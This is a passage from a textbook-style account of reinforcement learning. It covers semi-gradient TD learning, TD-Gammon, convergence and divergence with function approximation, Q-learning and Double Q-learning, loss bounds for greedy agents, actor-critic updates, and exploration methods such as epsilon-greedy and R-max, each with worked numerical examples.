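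Suppose the two weights are 0.5 and 0.2. The current state has features 1 and 3, the next state has features 1 and 4, there is no reward, and γ = 1. The estimates are 1.1 and 1.3, so the TD error is 0.2. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.52 and 0.26. The estimate for the current state is now 1.3, which was the original target. But the next state's estimate has also risen, to 1.56, so the TD error has grown to 0.26.

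Changing the weights changes both the estimate Û(s) and the TD target. True gradient descent on the squared TD error would account for both changes. The TD rule accounts only for the change in Û(s) and treats the target as fixed, so researchers call it a semi-gradient method. Learning from complete returns is true gradient descent, because a return doesn't depend on the weights.

Adding the missing part of the gradient might make the agent learn the wrong utilities. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B always ends with a reward of 1, and C always ends with 0. The true utilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0. These give a TD error of ±0.5 on the first step and 0 on the second, so the average squared error is 1/8. Utilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 give errors of ±0.25 on both steps, so the average squared error is 1/16. An agent that minimises the squared TD error therefore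 learns the wrong utilities for B and C, even with a separate table entry for each state.

### TD-Gammon

Around 1990, nobody knew whether the semi-gradient rule would work with a neural network on a hard problem. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, tried it on backgammon. Two players roll dice and race in opposite directions to move their 15 pieces each along a track of 24 points and off the board. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start, but can't land on a point held by two or more enemy pieces. A win counts double, as a "gammon", if the loser has not taken any pieces off the board.

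*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a network that received only the backgammon position, without any features that represent good strategy. Each side had four inputs for each point on the board, three to indicate one, two or three pieces and a fourth for any pieces beyond three. Six more inputs covered the pieces waiting to re-enter the board, the pieces already off it and whose turn it was, for a total of 198. Four outputs estimated the chances of a win and of a gammon for each side. Training used λ = 0.7 and a step size of 0.1. There was no reward until the end of the game, when the actual result replaced the next estimate.

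The network played both sides. For each roll, it scored every position it could legally move to, about 20 on average, and chose the best one for the player whose turn it was. It started with random weights, so its first games were random and often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit enemy pieces, protect its own and build blocking points, but it took several tens of thousands of games to learn subtler ideas.

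The best of these networks had 40 hidden units and played 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation. Tesauro compared it with networks that had the same inputs but learned to imitate an expert's moves in more than 15,000 positions. Over 10,000 games against Gammontool, a typical commercial program, the self-taught network won 66.2 percent and the best imitator 59.4 percent. It also won 55 percent of its games against the imitator. The self-taught network matched Neurogammon, an earlier program by Tesauro that had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad using hand-made features. The network played poorly once the two sides' pieces had passed each other, but this didn't affect its results against Gammontool, whose own routine finished the game for both players from that point.

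Some hidden units had become useful features. One measured Black's lead in the race, and another measured Black's prospects for an attack. From version 1.0 onward, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs, and the program became much stronger.

| Version | Training games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network (1991) | 200,000 | Computer programs | Level with Neurogammon |
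| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | Lost 13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | Five top players, including Kit Woolsey | Lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | Bill Robertie | Lost 1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 (1995) | 1.5 million | Neil Kazaross | Won a 25-point match |
| 3.1 (1998) | More than 6 million | Malcolm Davis | Lost 8 points in 100 games |

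Versions from 2.0 onward also looked further ahead, so longer training was not the only cause of the improvement. The samples are small, and a single game can shift the score a lot. In the 1998 match, the program lost 32 points in one game after wrongly doubling the stakes, so a margin of a few points is weak evidence of who is stronger.

Expert analysis is better evidence. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports Robertie's estimate that TD-Gammon 2.1 played within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Woolsey, who had analysed dozens of its games, considered its judgement of complex positions far better than his own. Both found it weaker in technical endings, where a person can calculate the answer.

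TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to move a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, risks a hit in exchange for a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon gave a higher rating to splitting the two rearmost pieces by moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point. In 1992, Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices many times with different dice rolls, and splitting did better. That analysis relied on TD-Gammon's own play, but a few top players then tried the move and did well in tournaments. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play, though it later came back for the roll of 2-1.

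### Good moves from inaccurate utilities

TD-Gammon's utility estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while the best move may be only a hundredth of a point better than the next best. It still chose well because the positions it compared were all one move away from the same position. Their inputs to the network were similar, so the errors in their estimates were also similar and mostly cancelled out when it compared them.

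Tesauro illustrates this with two moves whose probabilities of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates 0.842 and 0.843 is within 0.004 of both but picks the wrong move, while one that estimates 0.719 and 0.621 picks the right move despite much larger errors.

One of the two kinds of accuracy can even improve while the other gets worse. In a simplified ending with known winning chances, the network's error in predicting them kept falling during training, but its choice of moves usually peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then got worse. A falling prediction error therefore does not prove that an agent's decisions are improving.

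### Why backgammon suited the method

Tesauro gives several reasons for the success. The dice led the network into a wide variety of positions, whereas a program that plays itself at a game without chance can keep repeating a narrow set of games. Backgammon games end even when the moves are random, so the network always received a reward to learn from. A small change in the position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. Simple rules such as "lone pieces are bad" are enough to beat a typical human beginner, and the network could first learn such rules as a weighted sum of its inputs, then learn the exceptions.

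Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much of TD-Gammon's success was due to TD learning. They trained a similar network, with 3,980 weights all starting at zero, without using gradients or TD errors. In each round, a copy with slightly altered weights played a few games against the current champion. If the copy won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5 percent of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40 percent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

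Pollack and Blair concluded that the game and the self-play mattered more than the learning rule. In their champion's games, each side usually had a 15 to 85 percent chance of winning as long as the pieces could still hit each other, so a player could learn from the consequences of most moves. They believed their player was about as good as the 1992 network, though Tesauro partly disagreed, and they didn't claim it matched later versions. The experiment shows that backgammon is unusually easy to learn through self-play, but it doesn't rule out that TD learning helped.

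Other programmers soon repeated the result in backgammon. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), at least two of their programs also appeared to play better than any human. Chess and Go were much harder, because the value of a piece depends heavily on the pieces around it, which makes a weighted sum of the raw position a poor starting point, and because there are no dice to provide variety. Early experiments with TD learning in chess, Go and Othello were encouraging but came nowhere near TD-Gammon's level. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play* that researchers widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when one learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen.

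### When the weights converge

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) gives the best-known guarantee for TD learning with a function approximator. It covers an agent that follows a fixed policy, estimates utilities with a weighted sum of features, and updates the weights as it moves from state to state. The weights converge with probability 1 for any λ from 0 to 1 if no feature is a weighted sum of the others, the agent keeps returning to every state, and the step sizes shrink at the right rate.

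A weighted sum usually can't represent the true utilities exactly, so some error remains. A shorter account of the work, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives this limit:

final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × (smallest error that any weights can achieve)

The error is a root mean square in which each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 10 for λ = 0, 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0, it is 100. These factors are worst cases. If some set of weights gives the exact utilities, the agent finds it for any λ. A high λ has a better guarantee, but in experiments agents often learn faster with a lower one.

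In the proof, learning alternates between two operations. The first, the Bellman update, shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times what it was. The result is seldom a weighted sum of the features, so the second operation replaces it with the nearest weighted sum. If the distance weights each state by its share of the agent's visits, this replacement never moves two sets of estimates further apart, so the two operations together always bring them closer. With other weightings, the replacement can increase the distance by more than the Bellman update reduces it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that for any other way of sampling states, there is some process and some set of features for which one-step TD learning diverges.

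The theorem doesn't cover TD-Gammon, whose network was nonlinear and whose policy changed after every update. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges even when trained on the agent's own experience. The example was contrived, and they left open whether an ordinary neural network could also diverge this way.

### How estimates can grow without limit

The simplest example of divergence needs only one weight. Suppose the estimate for one state is w and the estimate for the next state is 2w. The reward between them is 0, and the agent updates only this transition. The TD error is γ × 2w − w, so each update gives

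w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8 percent per update, or about 107-fold in 50 updates. If all rewards are 0, the true utilities are also 0, so w = 0 would represent them perfectly. The growth occurs for any γ above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

Three ingredients together make this possible: function approximation, bootstrapping, and off-policy training, which means training on transitions in different proportions from those the agent's policy would produce. Researchers call the combination the "deadly triad". Removing any one of them cures the example:

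- With separate table entries, raising the first estimate would leave the second alone, and the first would settle at 0.99 times the second.
- With complete returns as targets, every target would be 0, and w would shrink by 10 percent per update.
- With the agent's own experience, the agent would also have to leave the second state. If that step ended the episode with no reward, its update would multiply w by 0.6, and each full trip would reduce w by about a third.

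Leemon Baird published a complete example in 1995, with seven states and eight weights. All rewards are 0, and the weights can represent the true utilities exactly. The weights still diverge if the agent updates all states equally often, even when each update uses the exact average over next states. The divergence therefore doesn't come from random noise or a shortage of weights.

Giving up function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy training has drawbacks. Without function approximation, an agent needs a table, which is impossible for large problems. Without bootstrapping, it has to learn from complete returns, which is often slower. Without off-policy training, it can't reuse old records or learn about one policy while it follows another.

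### Remedies and their costs

A target network is a copy of the value network that the agent uses only to calculate targets. The copy stays fixed for many updates, then is replaced with the latest version. DQN, DeepMind's Atari player, replaced its copy every 10,000 updates. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) tested DQN with and without a target network. Removing the target network lowered the score from 317 to 241 in Breakout and from 2,894 to 823 in Seaquest.

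In the two-state example, a target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. If the agent refreshes the copy every 50 updates, w moves towards 1.98 times its value at the start of each 50-update period, so it nearly doubles in each period instead of growing 107-fold. The old targets also delay the spread of new information from one state to another.

Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and others developed from 2008 onward, remove the divergence for weighted sums. They use true gradient descent on a different measure of error, which covers only the part of the average TD error that the features can represent. The agent learns a second set of weights to predict the TD error and uses these predictions to correct for the movement of its own target. In the two-state example, once the second set has settled, each update with α = 0.1 shrinks w by 9.6 percent. The agent has to store and update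 twice as many weights, though, and its designer has to tune a second step size. Learning is often slower than with the ordinary rule, and the utilities it converges to can still be inaccurate.

Another remedy is to have the network output a probability for each of many bins instead of a single number, as in the π\*0.6 robot system. A target that falls between two bins can be split between them. With bins at 0.3 and 0.4, for example, a target of 0.37 becomes a probability of 30% for the lower bin and 70% for the upper one. Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is large when the network gives the correct bins a low probability.

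With squared error, corrections grow in proportion to the error, so a few extreme targets can disrupt the whole network. With cross-entropy, the correction to each bin's score has a fixed limit. In *Stop Regressing* (2024), Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy in Atari games, robotic manipulation and chess without search, and results improved in all of them. They attribute the gains mainly to better handling of noisy and shifting targets. The designer has to choose the range of the bins, and the network can't represent returns outside it. The range also keeps estimates bounded, but they can still be wrong.

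### Training larger value networks

Larger language models have reliably done better with more data, but larger value networks often haven't. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) found that simply enlarging transformers that estimate action utilities made training unstable and performance worse. It traced this to the attention scores, which determine how much the network draws on each part of its input. These scores collapsed as the network grew. Preventing the collapse let performance improve by up to 43 percent from the smallest network to the largest.

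*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sizes of the weights and internal signals fixed and predicts a distribution of returns. With these changes, larger networks and more computation continued to improve performance on simulated control tasks. Larger networks can also be easier to train. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), Fu, Rybkin and colleagues found that using more examples per update quickly made the utility estimates of small networks less accurate, but not those of large ones.

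Some of the largest gains came from a method that does not use bootstrapping. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers, whereas most earlier work used two to five. The critic learned to tell which states the agent later reached from a given state and action. The extra depth improved performance 2- to 50-fold on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. These tasks involve reaching a specified goal, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of reward.

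*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested larger networks on long tasks, with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of recorded data. Many standard methods still levelled off far below the best possible performance. Shortening the chain of estimates helped much more, which suggests that accumulated errors limited performance more than network size did.

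## Choosing actions from learned utilities

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions, with no immediate reward for either and no discounting. The safe action always leads to state B, which has a utility of 0.75. The risky action leads with probability 0.6 to a state with a utility of 1.0, and with probability 0.4 to one with a utility of 0.2. The risky action's expected utility is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is less than 0.75, so the agent should take the safe action.

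This calculation needs a transition model as well as utilities. The risky action is better only if its chance of reaching the good state is above 0.6875, so an agent with perfect utilities would still choose wrongly if it believed the chance was 0.7. An error in the utilities can also lead to the wrong choice. If the agent underestimates U(B) by 0.1, it compares 0.65 with 0.68, takes the risky action and loses 0.07 on average. It would still choose correctly if it overestimated U(B) by 0.1.

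An agent that always takes the action that looks best one step ahead is called greedy.

### Learning the utility of actions

An agent doesn't need a model to choose if it learns action utilities, Q(s,a), instead of state utilities. Watkins's Q-learning does this with the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

This is the temporal-difference rule with a separate estimate for each action in each state. It uses the highest action utility in the next state as that state's utility.

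Suppose the estimate for the risky action is already 0.68, and α is 0.1. Taking the action raises the estimate to 0.712 if the agent reaches the good state and lowers it to 0.632 if it reaches the bad state. The rise of 0.032 happens 60 percent of the time and the fall of 0.048 happens 40 percent of the time, so they cancel out on average. The agent can therefore learn the value 0.68 without estimating the two probabilities.

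The update assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, even if it actually takes another. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy while following a different one. With a table of estimates, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the action utilities of the best policy, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at the right rate. Watkins recalls a graduate student named Peter Dayan pointing out that the proof in the original 1989 thesis did not establish this. Watkins and Dayan published a corrected proof in 1992.

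Sarsa, a similar method, replaces the maximum with the utility of the action that the agent takes next. Sutton and Barto compare the two on a grid where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Both agents choose a random action a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest path, but its random moves sometimes take it over the edge. Sarsa's estimates take these falls into account, so it learns a longer, safer path and collects more reward during training. If the agents gradually stopped making random moves, both would end up on the shortest path.

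*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, in the worst case, standard Q-learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as learning a model, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. The survey attributes this to the maximum in the Q-learning update.

### Scoring the position after a move

In a board game, a program can work out exactly which position each of its legal moves would produce, but not how the opponent will reply. It can therefore learn utilities for the positions just after its own moves, which Sutton and Barto call afterstates, and choose the move that leads to the position with the highest utility. TD-Gammon chose its moves this way. The program needs the rules of the game but not a model of the opponent.

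This approach also makes better use of experience. In noughts and crosses, different moves from different positions can lead to the same new position. A program that scores the resulting position learns about all of these moves at once, instead of having to learn a separate action utility for each.

The same idea works outside games. The car rental company in the earlier exercise knows how many cars each location will have after the overnight moves, but not how many customers will come the next day. There are 441 states and up to 11 possible moves in each, so the company would need up to 4,851 action utilities. It would need only 441 utilities if it learned them for the arrangements of cars after the moves instead.

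| What the agent learns | What it has to store | What it needs to know when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| State utilities | One number per state, plus the model if it has to learn one | Expected rewards and the probabilities of all next states |
| Action utilities | One number per action in each state | Nothing else |
| After-move utilities | One number per position that a move can produce | The immediate result and reward of each of its own actions |

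### How much a greedy agent can lose

Small errors in the utilities can't cause unlimited losses. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered a greedy agent with an exact model whose estimate for every state is within ε of the true utility under the best policy. From any state, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

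2γε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99.

Suppose the agent overestimates by ε the utilities of the states that a bad action leads to, and underestimates by ε those of the states that the best action leads to. It may then choose an action that is worse by up to 2γε. It could make a mistake of this size at every step, so the discounted losses could add up to 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ), which is the limit. For action utilities the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), because the errors affect the comparison between actions without being discounted.

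The loss can come close to this limit. In a University of Washington course exercise, students have to construct a case where the loss is at least half the limit. A single state with two actions can bring it even closer. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.19 and the other gives none, both lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. The true action utilities are 1.9 and 1.71. If the agent estimates them as 1.80 and 1.81, each estimate is off by 0.1, but the agent always chooses the action with no reward. Its loss is 1.9, just under the limit of 2.

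The agent can't calculate ε directly, because it doesn't know the true utilities, but it can find an upper bound. It applies one sweep of value iteration to its estimates and records the largest change, δ. Then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). If no estimate changes by more than 0.01 and γ = 0.9, every estimate is within 0.1 of the true utility.

A small loss in discounted return can still mean complete failure at a task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, the best policy has a return of about 0.006, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Singh and Yee therefore advise designers to choose rewards and discount factors so that small numerical errors can't hide such failures.

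*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the formula to agents that account for risk as well as the average return. Looking more than one step ahead can reduce the harm from inaccurate utilities, and *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes much of the board-game program AlphaZero's playing strength to this lookahead.

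### Better estimates, worse choices

An agent's choices depend more on how it ranks states than on how accurately it estimates their utilities, as TD-Gammon's play showed. In *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, Weaver and Baxter (1999) found that TD(λ) can start with the best policy and replace it with a worse one.

Their simplest example has two states, A and B. In either state, one action leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and the other action reverses these probabilities. The only reward is 1 for staying in B, so the agent should always try to reach B. With γ = 0.5, the true utilities under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

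The agent's function approximator has a single weight, w. It estimates the utility of A as 2w and of B as w, so it ranks B above A only if w is negative. But both true utilities are positive, so w has to be positive for the estimates to come close to them. Starting from w = −10, the estimates are −20 and −10, which are very inaccurate but in the right order. TD(λ) then moves w to 0.88, which gives the smallest average squared error, and the estimates become 1.76 and 0.88. The agent now tries to reach A. If it follows this new policy, the true utilities fall to 0.04 and 0.24.

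In this example the agent compares only the utilities of the next states and ignores the immediate reward. If it counted the reward as well, it would choose correctly in B but still wrongly in A.

The features in the two-state example were chosen to mislead, but Weaver and Baxter found a similar effect in backgammon. They trained many networks by self-play and tested them against PUBEVAL, the program that Pollack and Blair had also used as an opponent. In about half of the runs, play improved, got noticeably worse, then recovered and levelled off at winning about 80 percent of games.

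To find out why, they took a network from just before such a decline and made a copy of it. The original played without changing, and the copy learned by watching its games. They estimated the true utilities of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. As the copy learned, its win rate against PUBEVAL fell from 46 to 30 percent. Its prediction error rose at first, then fell by half while its play kept getting worse. Tesauro had seen something similar in simplified backgammon endings.

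### Learning differences between states

Weaver and Baxter's remedy, STD(λ), learns the difference in utility between states that compete with each other. It applies to problems in which each state has at most two possible next states, called siblings. The agent replaces the usual TD error with

r + γ[ U(s′) − U(sibling of s′) ] − [ U(s) − U(sibling of s) ]

In the two-state example, this moved w from 0.88 to about −0.98, which ranks the states correctly. Every starting weight gave the same result. Weaver and Baxter also proved that, in this example, learning with λ = 1 from a greedy policy never produces a worse policy.

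Another test of the method used the acrobot, a simulated two-link robot that swings like a gymnast on a high bar and can apply force only at its middle joint. The reward was the height of the robot's tip. The function approximator again had one weight, so the agent could only choose between a hand-written policy with a return of about 24.4 and its opposite, with a return of about 0.4. When trained on data from the better policy, TD(λ) learned a weight that produced the worse policy, while STD(λ) learned one that produced the better policy.

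Differential training, an earlier method by Dimitri Bertsekas, also learns differences, but between states from two separate runs. It can therefore spend effort on pairs of states that the agent never has to choose between. Weaver and Baxter constructed a three-state example where this leads to the wrong policy but STD(λ) finds the right one.

STD(λ)'s targets depend on how often the observed policy reaches each sibling, so they can have the wrong sign if that policy prefers the worse one. Both tests used a single feature that ranked states in the wrong order. They show that the method can correct this problem, but not whether it helps when the features are good. Weaver and Baxter did not test it on backgammon.

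### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated utility tends to overestimate that action's utility, even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose five actions all have a true utility of 0.5, and the estimates are 0.45, 0.52, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.54. Their average is 0.5, but the maximum is 0.58. Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so it passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

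Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect for n equally good actions. If the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high on average by

ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The overestimate is a third of ε for two actions, two-thirds for five and about 82 percent for ten. If one action is clearly better than the rest, there may be no overestimate. The problem should therefore be worse in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games, where few moves are.

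Thrun and Schwartz tested Q-learning on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the function approximator that worked best, the robot failed to learn at all when the discount factor γ was 0.98. With another approximator, the Q-value estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible return was 1.

Overestimation affects the agent's choices when it inflates the values of some actions more than others. In van Hasselt's roulette experiment in *Double Q-learning*, an agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an average loss of about 5 cents, or walk away with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a step size of 1/k on the k-th update, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 after 100,000 trials. Walking away always earned nothing, so its value would not be overestimated, and the agent would have kept betting.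 A step size that shrank more slowly reduced the estimates to about $9.60, still far too high.

The remedy that van Hasselt proposed in 2010 is to use two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, learned from separate experiences. At each step, the agent picks one table at random to update. If it picks Q₁, the update is

Q₁(s,a) ← Q₁(s,a) + α[ r + γQ₂(s′,a\*) − Q₁(s,a) ]

where a\* is the action with the highest Q₁ in the next state. If Q₁ overrates that action by chance, Q₂ probably doesn't, because its errors come from different experiences. The method takes twice the memory, but about the same amount of calculation per step. In the roulette experiment, its estimates approached the true values much faster.

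Double estimators can make the opposite error and underestimate the maximum utility. Suppose two actions have true utilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and Q₁, which is used to select the action, ranks them wrongly 30 percent of the time. The average Q₂ estimate for the selected action is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64, which is below the true maximum of 0.7.

Double DQN, a widely used adaptation of Double Q-learning for neural networks, trains only one network. It selects an action with that network and rates the action with an older copy, called the target network, so the two share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, instead trained two sets of action utilities, each of which supplied targets for the other. This reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and gave better overall results on 57 Atari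 games. The method performed more reliably when both sets were outputs of one shared network than when each had its own network.

Other methods combine several estimates. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes one that averages them to reduce noise and another that takes the lowest. TD3, a method for continuous movements, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that such methods mainly correct the targets, and that other causes of unstable learning have been explored less.

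### Training a separate policy

Choosing the action with the highest utility is difficult if there are infinitely many actions, such as all the forces a robot's motor can apply. A greedy agent can also switch actions abruptly after a tiny change in its estimates. Actor-critic methods avoid both problems by storing the policy separately from the utilities. The actor is a policy with adjustable weights, and it outputs a probability for each action or a distribution over a continuous range. The critic learns state utilities for the actor's current policy. The pole-balancing system of 1983 had this design, and so does PPO, a method used to train language models.

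As in the pole-balancing system, the TD error, r + γU(s′) − U(s), both corrects the critic and trains the actor. It can train the actor because it estimates the action's advantage: if the critic's utilities are exact, the average TD error after taking action a in state s is Q(s,a) − U(s). The actor changes its weights by

α × advantage × ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a|s) shows how to change each weight to make action a more likely. A positive advantage therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The logarithm makes the changes larger for rare actions, which compensates for the agent taking them less often.

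The actor could use the whole return in place of the advantage, but its updates would be much noisier. Suppose action X always gives a return of 10 and action Y a return of 11. The policy currently chooses X with probability 0.8 and Y with probability 0.2, so the state's utility is 10.2. The actor stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. In the standard version of this conversion, the gradient for X's score is 0.2 when the agent takes X and −0.8 when it takes Y. With α = 1, X's score changes as follows:

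| Action taken | Probability | Change using the return | Change using the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04 |
| Y | 0.2 | −0.8 × 11 = −8.8 | −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64 |
| Average | | −0.16 | −0.16 |

Both versions make X less likely by exactly the same amount on average. But using the return raises the score of X, the worse action, four times out of five, and the standard deviation of its changes is 18 times as large as the other version's.

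Subtracting the state's utility adds no bias. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so if one rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. The average gradient is therefore zero (here, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0), and multiplying it by U(s) still gives zero. The same is true for any number that doesn't depend on the action, so even an inaccurate U(s) adds no bias.

The other utility in the TD error, U(s′), does depend on the action, because the action affects which state comes next. Errors in it can make the actor learn the wrong action. In Weaver and Baxter's two-state example, with estimates of 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B, staying in A gives a TD error of −0.88 and moving to B gives −1.32, so the actor would wrongly learn to stay in A. If it used complete returns and subtracted only the inaccurate estimate for A, its average update would still favour moving to B.

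## Trying actions while the utilities are uncertain

An agent's choices determine which of its utility estimates improve. Suppose there is only one state and two actions. Action X always gives a reward of 0.5. Action Y gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.7. The agent tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing Y if there is a tie.

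If the first try of Y gives 0, the agent takes X from then on, so its estimate for Y stays at 0. The agent can also stop trying Y later, for example after one success and two failures, which give an average of 1/3. Altogether, it has a 3/7 chance, or about 43 percent, of settling on X permanently, after which it loses an average of 0.2 per step.

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimated utility. It corrects an estimate that is too high by taking the action and seeing the results, but an estimate that is too low can last because the agent avoids the action. In a textbook test on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, a greedy agent found the best action in only about a third.

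Exploitation means taking the action with the highest estimate, and exploration means taking another action to learn about it. Exploration usually brings less reward now, but what the agent learns can bring more later.

### Conditions for learning the best policy

*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) sets two conditions for an agent's exploration. The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, and its policy must become greedy in the limit.

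The most common form of exploration is the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule. With probability ε, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. A fixed ε meets the first condition but not the second. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the best action at most 91 percent of the time, even after it has learned which one is best.

A shrinking ε can meet both conditions. On the n-th visit to a state, the agent can use ε = c/n, where c is between 0 and 1. This falls towards zero slowly enough that the random actions never stop, whereas with ε = c/n² they would eventually stop. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa with ε = c/n learns the best policy with probability 1 if it stores its estimates in a table, uses suitable step sizes and can reach every state from every other.

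The proof gives no upper bound on how long this takes. With c = 0.5, an agent takes about four random actions in its first 1,000 visits to a state, and only about seven in its first million. The agent also adapts more and more slowly if the environment changes, which is a reason to keep ε fixed in practice.

### Why random exploration can take exponentially long

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a boat on an N by N grid. The boat starts at the top left. Each move takes it down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts N moves. A chest at the bottom right contains either treasure, worth +1, or a bomb, worth −1, with equal probability. The agent can open the chest only by moving right every time, and each move to the right reduces the reward by 0.01/N.

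An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability 1/2ᴺ. On average this takes 1,024 episodes for N = 10, about a million for N = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. (The paper's figure for N = 50, "over a quintillion", is about a thousand times too high.)

An ε-greedy agent does no better. The chest is worth 0 on average before the agent opens it, and moving towards it carries a penalty, so the greedy choice is to stay away. Exploring only when the agent will learn something from the next step isn't enough either. Once the agent knows what its actions do in the first square, moving right from there again gives it no new information, even though that is the only way to the chest. The agent has to plan several steps ahead to reach a place where it can learn, which Osband and colleagues call deep exploration.

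Many tasks don't require this, as TD-Gammon's success without deliberate exploration shows.

### Optimism and R-max

An optimistic agent assumes that an action it knows little about is good. The simplest version uses an exploration function, which replaces an action's estimated utility with the best possible utility until the agent has tried the action m times. With m = 20 in the example of X and Y, the chance of settling permanently on X falls from 43 percent to about 4 percent. But the agent would also try Y 20 times if Y were useless.

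R-max applies this idea to a whole world of states. As Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, describe it, the agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a model in which every action in every state leads to an imaginary paradise, where each step gives the highest possible reward, Rmax. It marks every action in every state as unknown.
2. It calculates the best policy for the next T steps in this model and follows it.
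3. It records the reward and next state after each action.
4. When it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that pair as known and replaces the paradise with the transition probabilities it has counted. It then calculates a new policy.

The agent never has to decide whether to explore or exploit. If its policy leads to unknown actions, it learns about them. If the policy is unlikely to reach any, the model is accurate for the actions the policy is likely to take, and the policy is close to the best one in the real world too. The number of unknown actions is finite, so the agent can't explore forever.

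Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max achieves an average reward within 2ε of the best possible (here ε is an allowed error, not a probability of acting at random). The number of steps R-max needs grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. T must be long enough for the best policy's average reward to settle near its long-run level. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) describes an earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee, but that algorithm had to choose explicitly between exploring and exploiting.

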